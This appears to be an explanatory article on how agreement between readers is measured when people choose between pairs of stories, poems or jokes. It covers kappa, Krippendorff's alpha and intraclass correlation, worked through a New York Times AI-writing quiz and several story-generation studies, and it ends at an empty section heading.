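# How Far People Agree When They Compare Stories, Poems and Jokes

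## Pairwise comparisons and how agreement is measured

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two things and picks the better one. Psychologists and market researchers have long used the method for faces, wines and packaging. With creative writing, a reader might compare two stories on the same theme, two poems, or two captions for one cartoon. Many readers who could not say whether a poem deserves a six or a seven out of ten can still say which of two poems they would rather read again. Comparing also removes the effect of some readers scoring more harshly than others. If one reader marks everything two points lower than another, they disagree on every score but may still make identical choices.

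Some studies force the reader to pick one text, while others allow ties. Two people who choose at random between two options will match half the time. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement statistics, points out that they will match only a third of the time if there is a third option and they use all three equally often. In that case, 57% agreement is further above chance than it would be in a forced choice. Researchers who collect ties but drop them before counting remove the pairs that people found hardest to separate, which raises agreement.

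An annotator is anyone, paid or volunteer, who records a judgment for a study. General readers are annotators without training in writing or criticism, while trained readers have studied or worked in literature, writing or comedy. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, an overview of agreement measures for language research, that working conditions also affect judgments. Flat pay per item rewards speed, and tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can inflate agreement. Like-minded experts may agree closely because they share a bias.

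Large collections of such comparisons exist mainly because developers of language models need them. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* describes the usual procedure. A chatbot produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a person selects the best one. Developers use many such selections to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts a score for any response. They then train the chatbot to maximise that score. Comparisons are also used to rank finished chat models. Visitors to a website see two anonymous answers and vote for one, and the site's operators turn the votes into a ranking. In both uses, it matters a good deal whether a second person would make the same choice. If a second person would agree only slightly more often than chance, the choice depends largely on who was asked.

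### Three things called agreement

Papers use the word "agreement" for at least three quantities, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

Agreement between people is the share of cases in which two annotators pick the same text from the same pair. This is raw agreement, written $P$ below.

Agreement with a reference label compares each choice with a single "preferred" mark that a dataset gives the pair, usually from a majority vote or from upvotes. Artstein and Poesio mention two older relatives of it, percentage agreement with an expert and percentage agreement with the majority. Figures of this kind run higher than agreement between people, for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose 69% of a large public prefers text A to text B. A reader drawn at random matches the majority 69% of the time. Two readers drawn at random match each other only if both pick A or both pick B, which happens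 with probability $0.69^2 + 0.31^2$, or about 57%. Nothing about the public's taste has changed between the two figures. Small panels make matters worse when each member's own vote helps to decide the majority: three people tossing coins will each match their panel's majority 75% of the time. (The label also hides how narrow the majority was.)

Self-consistency is how often an annotator repeats their earlier choice when shown the same pair again. It puts a rough ceiling on how often two annotators can be expected to agree. If readers all preferred the same text in each pair but picked the other 10% of the time through haste or indecision, each would repeat their own choice 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Any two readers would also agree 82% of the time, even though their tastes were identical.

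### Counting matches

With two annotators, raw agreement is easy to compute: count the pairs on which they made the same choice and divide by the number of pairs. With three or more, there are two conventions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, defines raw agreement as the fraction of items on which all annotators agree. The commoner practice, which goes back to the statistician Joseph Fleiss in 1971, is to take every possible pairing of annotators on an item and ask what fraction of the pairings match. If $n$ annotators judge item $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose option $j$, the agreement on that item is

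$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

and $P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. When five people split four to one, 12 of the 20 ordered pairings match, so $P_i$ is 0.6. A three-to-two split gives 0.4.

The conventions give very different numbers for the same votes. Three annotators who choose by coin toss are unanimous on a quarter of pairs, but any two of them agree on half. When three annotators must each pick one item from every pair, raw agreement is $P = (1 + 2U)/3$, where $U$ is the unanimity rate, so a study in which all three agree 40% of the time has a raw agreement of 60%.

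Published agreement figures often lack a margin of error. James counts this as a fault because a bare number looks more precise than it is. If two annotators judge 100 pairs and agree on 57, the 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. With 1,000 pairs and the same rate of agreement, the interval narrows to about three points on either side.

### Correcting for chance

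Half of all matches in a forced choice would occur if both annotators ignored the texts. Chance-corrected measures subtract that part and rescale what is left, so that 0 stands for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best-known measures share one formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement found beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could have found. Where the measures differ is in the chance term $P_e$, the agreement one would expect from people who choose without looking. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, takes each person's own habits as given: if annotator 1 uses option $c$ in a share $p_{1c}$ of cases and annotator 2 in a share $p_{2c}$, then

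$$P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\, p_{2c}$$

Fleiss' kappa, which handles several annotators, estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's votes, finding each option's overall share, and adding up the squares of those shares. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient that does the same pooling for two annotators.

Artstein and Poesio give an invented example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One annotator labels 30 utterances as statements, and the other labels 40. The results depend on how chance agreement is modelled, but they differ little among models that use the annotators' actual labels. The last row shows Krippendorff's alpha, explained below, for the same data.

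| Measure | What "chance" means | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (Bennett and colleagues, 1954) | Every option equally likely | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Scott's pi | One set of shares, pooled from both annotators | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Separate shares for each annotator | 0.540 | 0.348 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, adjusted for sample size | 0.543 | 0.344 |

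For a balanced forced choice all of this collapses into something very simple. If each annotator picks the left-hand text about half the time, the chance term is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{P - 0.5}{0.5} = 2P - 1$$

If chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement of 57% is equivalent to a kappa of 0.14. Both figures describe the same level of agreement, although 57% sounds like a modest majority and 0.14 sounds like almost nothing. The 50% figure remains a close approximation when annotators slightly favour one side. If both pick the left text 55% of the time, chance agreement rises only to 50.5%.

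For each level, the last column below shows how a large group of people would divide if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

| Raw agreement | Kappa, balanced forced choice | Equivalent split on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 50 to 50 |
| 57% | 0.14 | 69 to 31 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 77 to 23 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 85 to 15 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89 to 11 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95 to 5 |

Artstein and Poesio argue that raw percentages of agreement cannot be compared across studies, because the amount of agreement expected by chance differs between them. They are clearly right about studies that sort items into categories that differ in number and frequency. The objection is much weaker when comparing two balanced forced-choice studies, because chance agreement is one half in both.

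*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. A threshold of 0.67 is also common in research on language. In a forced choice, a kappa of 0.6 means that two people agree on four pairs out of five. James notes that no such cutoff is universally accepted, and these cutoffs may not apply to poems at all. Artstein and Poesio justify measuring agreement on the ground that consistent annotators must have absorbed the same guidelines, so inconsistency points to a mistaken annotator or a bad scheme. But people asked which of two poems they like better have no guidelines to absorb, so a low kappa may only mean that their tastes differ.

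### When one answer is much commoner

Chance correction matters when votes are lopsided. Artstein and Poesio describe a collection in which 95% of utterances are statements. Two people who guessed in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. Artstein gives a more extreme example from biology, where annotators search about 19,000 words for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words with none in common would still agree on 98% of the text, but their kappa would be about $-0.01$.

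When readers compare pairs of texts, whether their votes look lopsided can depend on how the researcher labels them. In an invented study, two readers judge the same 100 pairs, each with one text by a human and one by a machine, shown in random order. Both pick the human text in 67 pairs and the machine text in 7, and they differ on the other 26, so raw agreement is 74%. Each reader chooses the human text in 80 pairs overall.

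If the researcher records each vote as "left" or "right", each reader presses left about 50 times because the order is random. Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is 0.48. If she records the same votes as "human" or "machine", chance agreement rises to $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and kappa falls to $(0.74 - 0.68)/0.32$, about 0.19. If the readers had differed on 32 pairs instead of 26, kappa would have been 0.36 with the first coding and 0 with the second.

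Both codings are valid. Left and right carry no information about the texts, so kappa on that coding measures how far readers agree about which text is better, for whatever reason. The human/machine coding treats a general preference for human writing as part of chance, so kappa measures whether readers also agree on the particular pairs where the machine did better. The first figure is the relevant one for whether people pick the same text. Which coding a paper uses matters, because readers can often pick the same text and still have a kappa near zero on the second coding.

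### Missing votes and graded answers

Large comparison projects seldom have every annotator judge every pair. Cohen's kappa needs two people who judged the same items, and Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of votes on each. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement one would expect if the votes had fallen on the items at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation. Every vote on an item is matched with every other vote on it, with weights that let each vote count once however many people judged the item. An item with a single vote drops out, as there is nothing to match it with. For two annotators and two options the formula reduces to

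$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\, n_1}$$

where $n$ is the total number of votes, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the votes for each option, and $o_{01}$ is the number of items on which the annotators differ. In Krippendorff's smallest example two people judge ten items and agree on six. Between them they cast 14 votes for one option and 6 for the other, and alpha is $1 - 19 \times 4/84$, or 0.095. The $2P - 1$ rule would have given 0.20. Six matches in ten is a weaker showing when both people mostly gave the same answer anyway.

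With two annotators and no missing labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa, though James describes the two as equivalent. On the utterances above, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348. In large samples, alpha approaches Scott's pi.

Alpha can also handle graded answers, such as "much better" and "slightly better", by counting small disagreements less than large ones. The result depends on the weighting. For one set of 40 matchable values on a scale from 1 to 5, Krippendorff obtains 0.743 when every mismatch counts equally and 0.849 when mismatches are weighted by the square of their distance.

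### Scores, and the reliability of an average

Some studies of creative writing ask for a score on each text instead of a choice between two. The usual measure there is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that is due to the texts. In the common version that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, the score that annotator $j$ gives text $i$ is a sum of four parts:

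$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

The overall average is $\mu$, the general standing of the text is $s_i$, the annotator's leniency is $r_j$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The remainder includes slips of attention. It also includes this reader's particular fondness for this text, which a single round of scores cannot separate from a slip. The ICC for one annotator is then a ratio of variances:

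$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The digits in an ICC's name distinguish its variants. A leading 1 means each text has its own random set of annotators, a 2 means the annotators represent a larger population, and a 3 means the results concern only the annotators in the study. A 3 usually also means the measure ignores differences in leniency between annotators. For comparison, *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* reports single-score ICCs between 0.47 and 0.78 on its training essays, depending on the topic.

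The second digit matters most to anyone comparing studies. It records whether the figure is the reliability of one person's score or of an average over $k$ people. Averages are steadier, since individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If $r$ is the reliability of a single annotator, the reliability of the average of $k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

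When the average correlation between two annotators is $r = 0.2$, which most handbooks would call poor, the average of five annotators' judgments has a reliability of 0.56. This rises to 0.71 with ten annotators and 0.83 with twenty, even though the individual annotators are no better at judging.

Real data follow the Spearman-Brown formula closely, even in fields far from literature. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, the scores for how well handlers controlled their dogs had an ICC of 0.168 for one rater and 0.752 for the average. The formula also gives 0.752 for the average of 15 raters. *Better Together*, a study of how people grade written intelligence reports, found an average-score ICC of 0.498 with two raters, 0.608 with three and 0.897 with 15. The two-rater figure implies a reliability of about 0.33 for a single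 rater. Reporting only the 15-rater figure would give the impression that the raters agreed almost unanimously.

The formula also applies to votes. With only two options, alpha treats a mismatch as an ICC would, so $2P - 1$ from a balanced forced choice can stand in for $r$. If readers agree 57% of the time, $r = 0.14$, and the share of 25 such readers who prefer one text has a reliability of 0.80. Two papers could therefore describe the same votes, with one reporting barely any agreement between readers and the other reporting a reliable crowd preference.

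### A worked example: the New York Times quiz

On 9 March 2026 *The New York Times* published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans? Take Our Quiz", by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, as Tures recounts in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*. The quiz had five forced choices, each between a passage by a well-known author and one by Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The journalists had asked the model to choose a piece of strong writing and then write a version in its own voice. The instructions, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), told readers to choose the sample they liked better, "regardless of how it may have been written."

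A quiz-taker copied the percentages below, along with the passages, into a forum post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. The last column is calculated from those percentages.

| Human passage | Claude's passage | Chose human | Chose Claude | Chance that two readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian*: war endures like stone | A boy asks why a church has no roof | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
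| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea*: magic and balance | Healers and the cost of remedies | 51% | 49% | 50.0% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World*: science as a source of spirituality | The calcium in our bones came from stars | 35% | 65% | 54.5% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall*: the power of concealment | A letter with several meanings | 56% | 44% | 50.7% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | Burying an owl | 52% | 48% | 50.1% |
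| Average | | 48.8% | 51.2% | 51.1% |

The calculation needs only the shares. Draw two readers at random from a large crowd in which a proportion $p$ chose the human passage. They agree if both chose it or if neither did:

$$P = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)^2$$

The right-hand form shows why the values in the last column vary so little. It squares $2p - 1$, which is one side's lead over the other, so a lead of 12 percentage points, as for Mantel, adds only 0.7 of a point to the agreement. On average, two readers picked the same passage 51.1% of the time, a kappa of about 0.02. Coding the votes as human and machine makes no difference here because the overall shares are nearly even.

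The other measures of agreement give different results for the same votes. A randomly chosen reader sided with the majority 54.8% of the time. If the published author were used as the reference label, readers would have matched it 48.8% of the time.

An even split can mean that readers were indifferent or that two firmly opposed camps were equal in size, and the shares alone don't show which. The forum post has a little evidence of opposed camps. Its author strongly preferred the human writing in every case, while a commenter called Claude's passage about the letter really good and analysed it at length. Total scores don't settle this either. Three of the author's friends each chose the human passage three times out of five, but two people with that score may have made the same choice on as few as one pair. Only asking the same readers again would separate the two explanations.

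A more widely circulated figure comes from *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, a post on SmarterX's company blog, which reported that 54% of more than 86,000 quiz-takers preferred the machine's passages. The five shares average 51.2%. The figures probably differ because 54% counts people who chose Claude at least three times in five, while 51.2% counts choices. If each reader's five choices were independent, the shares would put the first figure at about 52%. The two tallies may also date from different times. With that many quiz-takers, the sampling error on each share is under 0.2 of a percentage point, so the crowd's preference for the machine's passage over Sagan's is nearly certain, even though any two of its members would agree hardly more often than chance.

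Critics objected that the quiz's passages were short and isolated, and FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics and graphics, suggested that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. Another objection was that the two texts in a pair often differed in subject as well as style, so a vote for the fish over the owl might not be a vote on the prose. Read argues that many people tried to spot the machine and then preferred the passage that sounded human. All of these objections bear on whether the quiz shows that machines write well. Read's does less to explain the low agreement, because if most readers had used the same rule of thumb, they would have tended to choose the same answers.

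The choice of pairs had far more influence. The Sagan pair alone accounts for about 85% of the quiz's agreement above chance. Kappa would have been 0.09 if all five pairs had divided readers as that one did, and it is 0.004 for the other four alone.

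## Agreement on pairs of stories

In studies that ask people to choose between two stories, reported agreement between two readers ranges from 52% to more than 90%. The lowest figures come from studies of how tastes differ, and the highest from papers in which researchers tested their own story generators. But the studies also used very different pairs of stories, and some of the figures measure something other than how often two people make the same choice.

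### Scores before choices

In early work on story evaluation, annotators mostly scored one story at a time. *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes three collections of such scores. OpenMEVA gives each of 2,000 stories one overall score from 1 to 5. StoryER holds about 46,000 scores for qualities such as style and character development, and HANNA holds about 19,000 for qualities such as surprise and coherence. Researchers averaged such scores to rank story generators. In 2022 Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky objected that this averaging relies on assumptions about annotators that are often false, and can even give the reverse of people's actual preferences.

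Wang and colleagues used HANNA to test whether comparing stories also produces more agreement. They measured how far annotators agreed on the scores of single stories, and then on the difference between two stories' scores. Agreement rose from 0.484 to 0.590 for coherence and from 0.504 to 0.567 for relevance to the prompt. It hardly changed for empathy and engagement, and fell slightly for complexity.

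In this test, though, the annotators scored stories rather than choosing between two. Subtracting one score from another removes each annotator's general leniency, and that alone can raise agreement. The HANNA result is a reason to prefer differences to raw scores, but it is weak evidence of how often readers would choose the same story if they saw the two side by side.

### Random extracts

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, hired 60 people through the freelance site Upwork to compare pairs of extracts. Each person read 100 pairs and picked the extract they preferred, or answered "unsure". The extracts were 150 words long and began at random points in longer texts: old novels from Project Gutenberg, previews of modern fiction, amateur stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, workshop stories by expert writers, and some poems. People wrote both texts in 1,400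 of the 2,000 pairs, and a language model wrote one of the two in the other 600. Most pairs were matched at random, so a reader might compare part of a Victorian novel with part of a Reddit fantasy story.

Twenty trios of people each judged a set of 100 pairs. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.14 across the trios and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. With no "unsure" option and both choices equally common, raw agreement would be 57% at the average kappa, 49% at the lowest and 69% at the highest. People could answer "unsure", so the true percentages are probably lower. If they had done so one time in ten, chance agreement would drop to about 42%, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean raw agreement of 50%.

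Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement. Chung and colleagues discarded the answers of two of the first 15 participants, who had spent less than ten seconds on each pair. They then added two attention checks and dropped one later participant who failed them. Two checks in 100 pairs will catch someone who isn't reading at all, but not someone who skims. Everyone also received the same $100 however long they took.

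Kappa had a standard deviation of 0.10 between trios, and sampling error on 100 pairs accounts for only about 0.06 of that. So the trios really did differ in how much they agreed, either because some had like-minded members or because some sets of pairs were easier. A researcher who hired only one trio could have reported a kappa of 0.38, or of zero, from the same design.

### Close pairs

Agreement was lower still in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (version of November 2026). The researchers tested whether "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, write better fiction than models without that training. They had models write stories of 400 to 600 words on each of 20 premises. In 40 pairs, one story was by OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other by its predecessor, GPT-4o. In another 20, one was by DeepSeek-R1 and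 the other by DeepSeek-V3. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, selected from 70 applicants, judged all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written each story.

For each pair, the students made six forced choices. Five were about the qualities in the Psychological Depth Scale, which Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced in 2024, and the sixth was about overall preference.

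| Question | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.186 |
| Emotion provoked | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 |

If all seven students had tossed coins, raw agreement on 60 pairs would fall between 47.2% and 52.8% in 95 out of 100 studies. Agreement on overall preference, authenticity and complexity is within that range, while agreement on empathy is far above it. The students evidently shared some idea of which story showed more empathy, but they agreed much less about which they preferred. The researchers attribute this to readers giving the qualities different weights.

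The stories in a pair could be very similar. In one premise, a god with a humble shrine chooses a parting gift for a woman who has visited every year since she was a girl. Two of the models' stories from this premise end the same way, with the dying woman becoming a child again. The students split four to three over a pair from this premise. One preferred the story that was "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", while another thought the other story went deeper into the god's character.

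All seven students had the same overall preference on three pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that readers agree when the difference is clear, but three unanimous pairs are weak evidence for that. If the students had chosen at random, all seven would have agreed on a given pair one time in 64. That would produce about one unanimous pair among 60 pairs on average, and three or more about 7% of the time. The students' comments are somewhat better evidence. On one of the unanimous pairs, they praised the winner's imagery and dialogue and complained that the loser "takes too long to reach the prompt."

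Haste is a possible explanation here too. The fastest student spent a median of 108 seconds on a pair. The two stories together averaged about 1,070 words, so reading them in that time would take nearly 600 words a minute, with no time left for the six questions. The researchers kept this student's answers because they came from an experienced professional reader who worked at a steady pace. They also showed that dropping any one student moved the overall results by at most 4.1 percentage points. Those results concern which model won, but the effect on agreement is easy to work out. Each student takes part in six of the 21 possible pairings of students, so if the fastest had answered entirely at random, agreement among the other six would still be only about 53%.

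### How large was the drop from 2024?

Harel-Canada and colleagues had five people rate each of 97 stories on the same scale. Some of the stories came from Reddit and others from 2023 language models, many of them weak. The researchers who ran the student panel argue that these readers agreed more than the students because the stories differed much more in quality. How much more they agreed depends heavily on the statistic used.

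The September version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reported a "dramatic drop" from an alpha of about 0.72 in 2024 to 0.070 among the students. The November version compares intraclass correlations (ICCs) instead. The average of five readers had an ICC of 0.60 in 2024 and about 0.27 among the students. For a single reader, the November version gives ICCs of 0.24 and 0.08, calculated directly from the votes and ratings. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to the five-reader figures gives about 0.23 and 0.07, which differ slightly because the published figures are averages over five qualities. The reliability of a single reader therefore fell by a factor of three, whereas the September comparison suggested a factor of ten. The alpha of 0.72 probably described something other than agreement between individual readers, since that would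 be hard to reconcile with a one-reader ICC of 0.24 on the same ratings.

Even a factor of three overstates the change. The readers of 2024 gave scores from 1 to 5, and the students made either-or choices, which carry less information and so have lower correlations. A rough conversion puts both on the same footing. Suppose two readers' scores correlate at $r$, are roughly bell-shaped and never tie. If each reader simply prefers the story to which they gave the higher score, they will pick the same one from a random pair with probability

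$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.24$ this gives 58%, while the students agreed 54% of the time on the same five qualities. By this estimate, the "dramatic drop" is about four percentage points, and the 2024 readers, who read a mix of good and poor stories, would have agreed about as often as the readers of random extracts in *LiteraryTaste*.

### Two cases of high agreement

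In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write better fiction by having a frozen copy of it compare its drafts. Three annotators then compared stories by the trained and untrained versions on 500 prompts. All three were native English speakers and professionals with some creative writing experience. They did not know which version had written which story, and the order was random.

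The three annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of pairs, and agreement between any two of them ranged from 76.8% to 84.8%. The unanimity rate implies that agreement between two annotators averaged 80.5%, with a margin of error of about three points.

Motwani and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.548, which they describe as moderate and in line with earlier work on creative writing. The $2P - 1$ rule would give 0.61. The likely reason for the gap is that they coded each vote as "trained" or "untrained", which would raise chance agreement to 58% and put kappa at about 0.53, close to the published value. The students' alphas rest on left/right coding, so the number to set beside their 0.038 is 0.61. (Coding the students' votes by model would also have lowered their average alpha, from 0.070 to 0.048.)

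Agreement was higher again in *STORYTELLER* (2025), which presents a system that plans a long story as a chain of small events before writing it. Its stories averaged 7,594 words. Native English speakers compared them with stories from six other systems, and at least two people judged each pair. They preferred *STORYTELLER*'s story in 84% of comparisons on average. The paper gives a separate Cohen's kappa for the comparison with each of the six other systems.

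| Opponent | Average length in words | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,076 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 5,173 | 0.813 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1,578 | 0.733 |
| LongWriter-glm4-9b | 5,191 | 0.660 |
| LongWriter-llama3.1-8b | 5,659 | 0.604 |
| DOC v2 | 7,323 | 0.588 |

All the opponents except DOC v2, another planning system, were told to write at least 3,000 words, but GPT-4o wrote only about a third of that. Annotators who wanted a long story could easily agree on which to choose. Agreement generally falls as the opponents' stories get longer, except with Qwen2-72B, whose stories were long but padded with repeated paragraphs, a flaw that any reader would notice.

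The raw agreement implied by these kappas again depends on how the researchers coded the votes. With left/right coding, a kappa of 0.588 corresponds to 79% agreement and 0.850 to 93%. With coding by system, the figures would be about 88% and 98%, because the annotators so often preferred the same system.

### Agreeing about systems and agreeing about stories

Readers who disagree about individual stories may still agree closely about which system writes better ones. In *EvolvR*, Wang and colleagues had four professional screenwriters rate stories by four versions of one language model on six qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. The published averages are all multiples of 1/80, which is consistent with each screenwriter scoring the same 20 stories from each version once.

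When Wang and colleagues averaged each screenwriter's scores for each version, the correlation between any two screenwriters was above 0.91. On individual stories, the correlations averaged only 0.49 to 0.59, depending on the pair. The screenwriters agreed most on relevance to the prompt, with a correlation of up to 0.88 for one pair, while correlations on surprise were as low as 0.35. By the conversion above, correlations of 0.49 to 0.59 mean that two of these screenwriters would rank two stories the same way on a given quality 66% to 70% of the time.

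The gap between stories and systems comes from averaging. The Spearman-Brown formula describes what happens when one averages over readers, and here the average runs over stories. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance between systems, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance between stories by the same system that both judges see alike, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance peculiar to one judge and one story. If each judge averages $m$ stories per system, the correlation between their averages is

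$$r_m = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_s^2/m}{\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)/m}$$

Suppose differences between systems account for 5% of the variance in ratings, shared views of individual stories for 45%, and personal reactions for the remaining 50%. Two judges' ratings will correlate at 0.50 on single stories and at 0.92 on averages of 100 stories, because averaging cancels most of the personal reactions but keeps the small differences between systems.

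The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, for three reasons. Each correlation is based on only four points, one for each version of the model. One version, which had learned by imitating existing stories, averaged 3.17, while the others averaged between 3.46 and 3.59, so the scores of any two screenwriters who both disliked it would correlate highly even if they disagreed about the other three. Wang and colleagues had also told the screenwriters to use HANNA's human ratings as a benchmark, which would make their scores more similar at both levels.

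Averaging doesn't guarantee that judges will agree about systems either. The formula assumes that judges differ only in their reactions to particular stories, but they can also differ in how much they like a system's overall style. One of the seven students chose the reasoning model's story in 48 of 60 pairs, and another chose it in only 22. More pairs would have given a clearer picture of each student's preference, but wouldn't have made the two preferences more similar.

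### What separates the high figures from the low

The table makes the studies comparable. The students' raw agreement is the published figure, and the other percentages are calculated from the published statistics.

| Study | Annotators | Pairs | Published statistic | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, overall preference | 7 students | 60 | Alpha 0.038 | 51.9% |
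| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, empathy | 7 students | 60 | Alpha 0.186 | 59.2% |
| Chung and colleagues | 60 readers, 3 per pair | 2,000 | Fleiss' kappa 0.14 | 57% or less |
| Wang and colleagues, single stories | 4 screenwriters | Scores, no pairs | Correlation 0.49 to 0.59 | 66% to 70% |
| Motwani and colleagues | 3 professionals | 500 | Fleiss' kappa 0.548 | 80.5% |
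| *STORYTELLER*, against DOC v2 | 2 or more per pair | Drawn from 200 prompts | Cohen's kappa 0.588 | 79% or 88% |
| *STORYTELLER*, against GPT-4o | 2 or more per pair | Drawn from 200 prompts | Cohen's kappa 0.850 | 93% or 98% |

The quality gap, meaning the difference in how highly people generally regard the two texts, has the best evidence because its effect on agreement appears within single studies. *STORYTELLER*'s annotators agreed most when the opponent's stories were far too short or visibly broken. The students showed the same pattern, but more weakly. On empathy, they chose R1's story over V3's 53% of the time, with an alpha of 0.05. They chose the story by GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting over GPT-4o's 69% of the time, with an alpha of 0.29.

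However, the trained model's overall lead explains only part of the agreement that Motwani and colleagues found. If each annotator had favoured the trained model 70.5% of the time but otherwise chosen at random, any two would have agreed on 58% of pairs. They agreed on 80%, so they must often have preferred the untrained model's story in the same pairs. A model as small as Qwen3-4B may write unevenly, and annotators would easily agree to reject a story that becomes incoherent halfway through, but the published figures don't show whether that happened.

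Readers can also disagree about two texts that are very different. The extracts in *LiteraryTaste* differed in period, subject, genre and the skill of their authors, and agreement was still low. The same participants had filled in a survey about their reading, and their alpha for the genres they enjoyed was only 0.06. People who like different genres have an obvious reason to disagree about a romance and a ghost story. Giving both stories the same prompt removes much of that reason. But the students, whose pairs also shared a prompt, agreed least of all, so a common prompt seems to help only when one of the stories is plainly better.

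Average agreement between two people does not depend on panel size, although chance affects the result more when the panel is small. Among Chung and colleagues' 20 trios, the highest kappa was 0.38. Motwani and colleagues' trio reached 0.61, which is far enough above that for a lucky choice of three people to be unlikely as the whole explanation for its higher agreement. Unanimity rates, however, fall quickly as a panel grows. Three annotators were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs and seven students on 5%, but part of that difference comes from panel size. If readers at large had split 89 to 11 on every one of the 500 pairs, as agreement of 80.5% implies, a panel of seven would have been unanimous on about 44% of them.

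The effect of the instructions is harder to judge. Motwani and colleagues asked which story was better overall, considering engagement, craft and artistic merit. Chung and colleagues asked which text people preferred. Someone can prefer one story while admitting that the other is better made, so a question about merit may well draw more uniform answers. No readers in these studies were asked both questions. Training in the criteria wasn't enough by itself to produce agreement. The students had attended an introductory session on the five qualities and had the definitions on screen for every pair. These studies can't show whether professional experience makes a difference, because their annotators judged different stories.

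The last possible influence is the researchers' own interests. A high kappa helps researchers who want readers to trust a win rate for their own system, and both *STORYTELLER* and *Rubric Curriculum RL* use their agreement figures this way. Low agreement equally suits Chung and colleagues, whose dataset is meant to help developers build models for individual tastes. These interests can affect the figures without any misreporting, because researchers choose the opponents and the prompts. A comparison with a model that stops after 1,076 words will produce both a high win rate and a high kappa. But *STORYTELLER*'s annotators also reached a kappa of 0.588 against DOC v2, whose stories were nearly as long as its own, so length can't explain all of the agreement. An independent group could test the reported figures by hiring new readers to compare the same pairs.

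## Trained writers compared with general readers

The best way to test whether training makes readers agree more is to give trained and general readers the same texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did this with pairs of short literary excerpts and measured agreement within each group. Its main question was the legal one of whether AI imitations of well-known authors could compete with human writing in the market.

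### One set of pairs, two groups of readers

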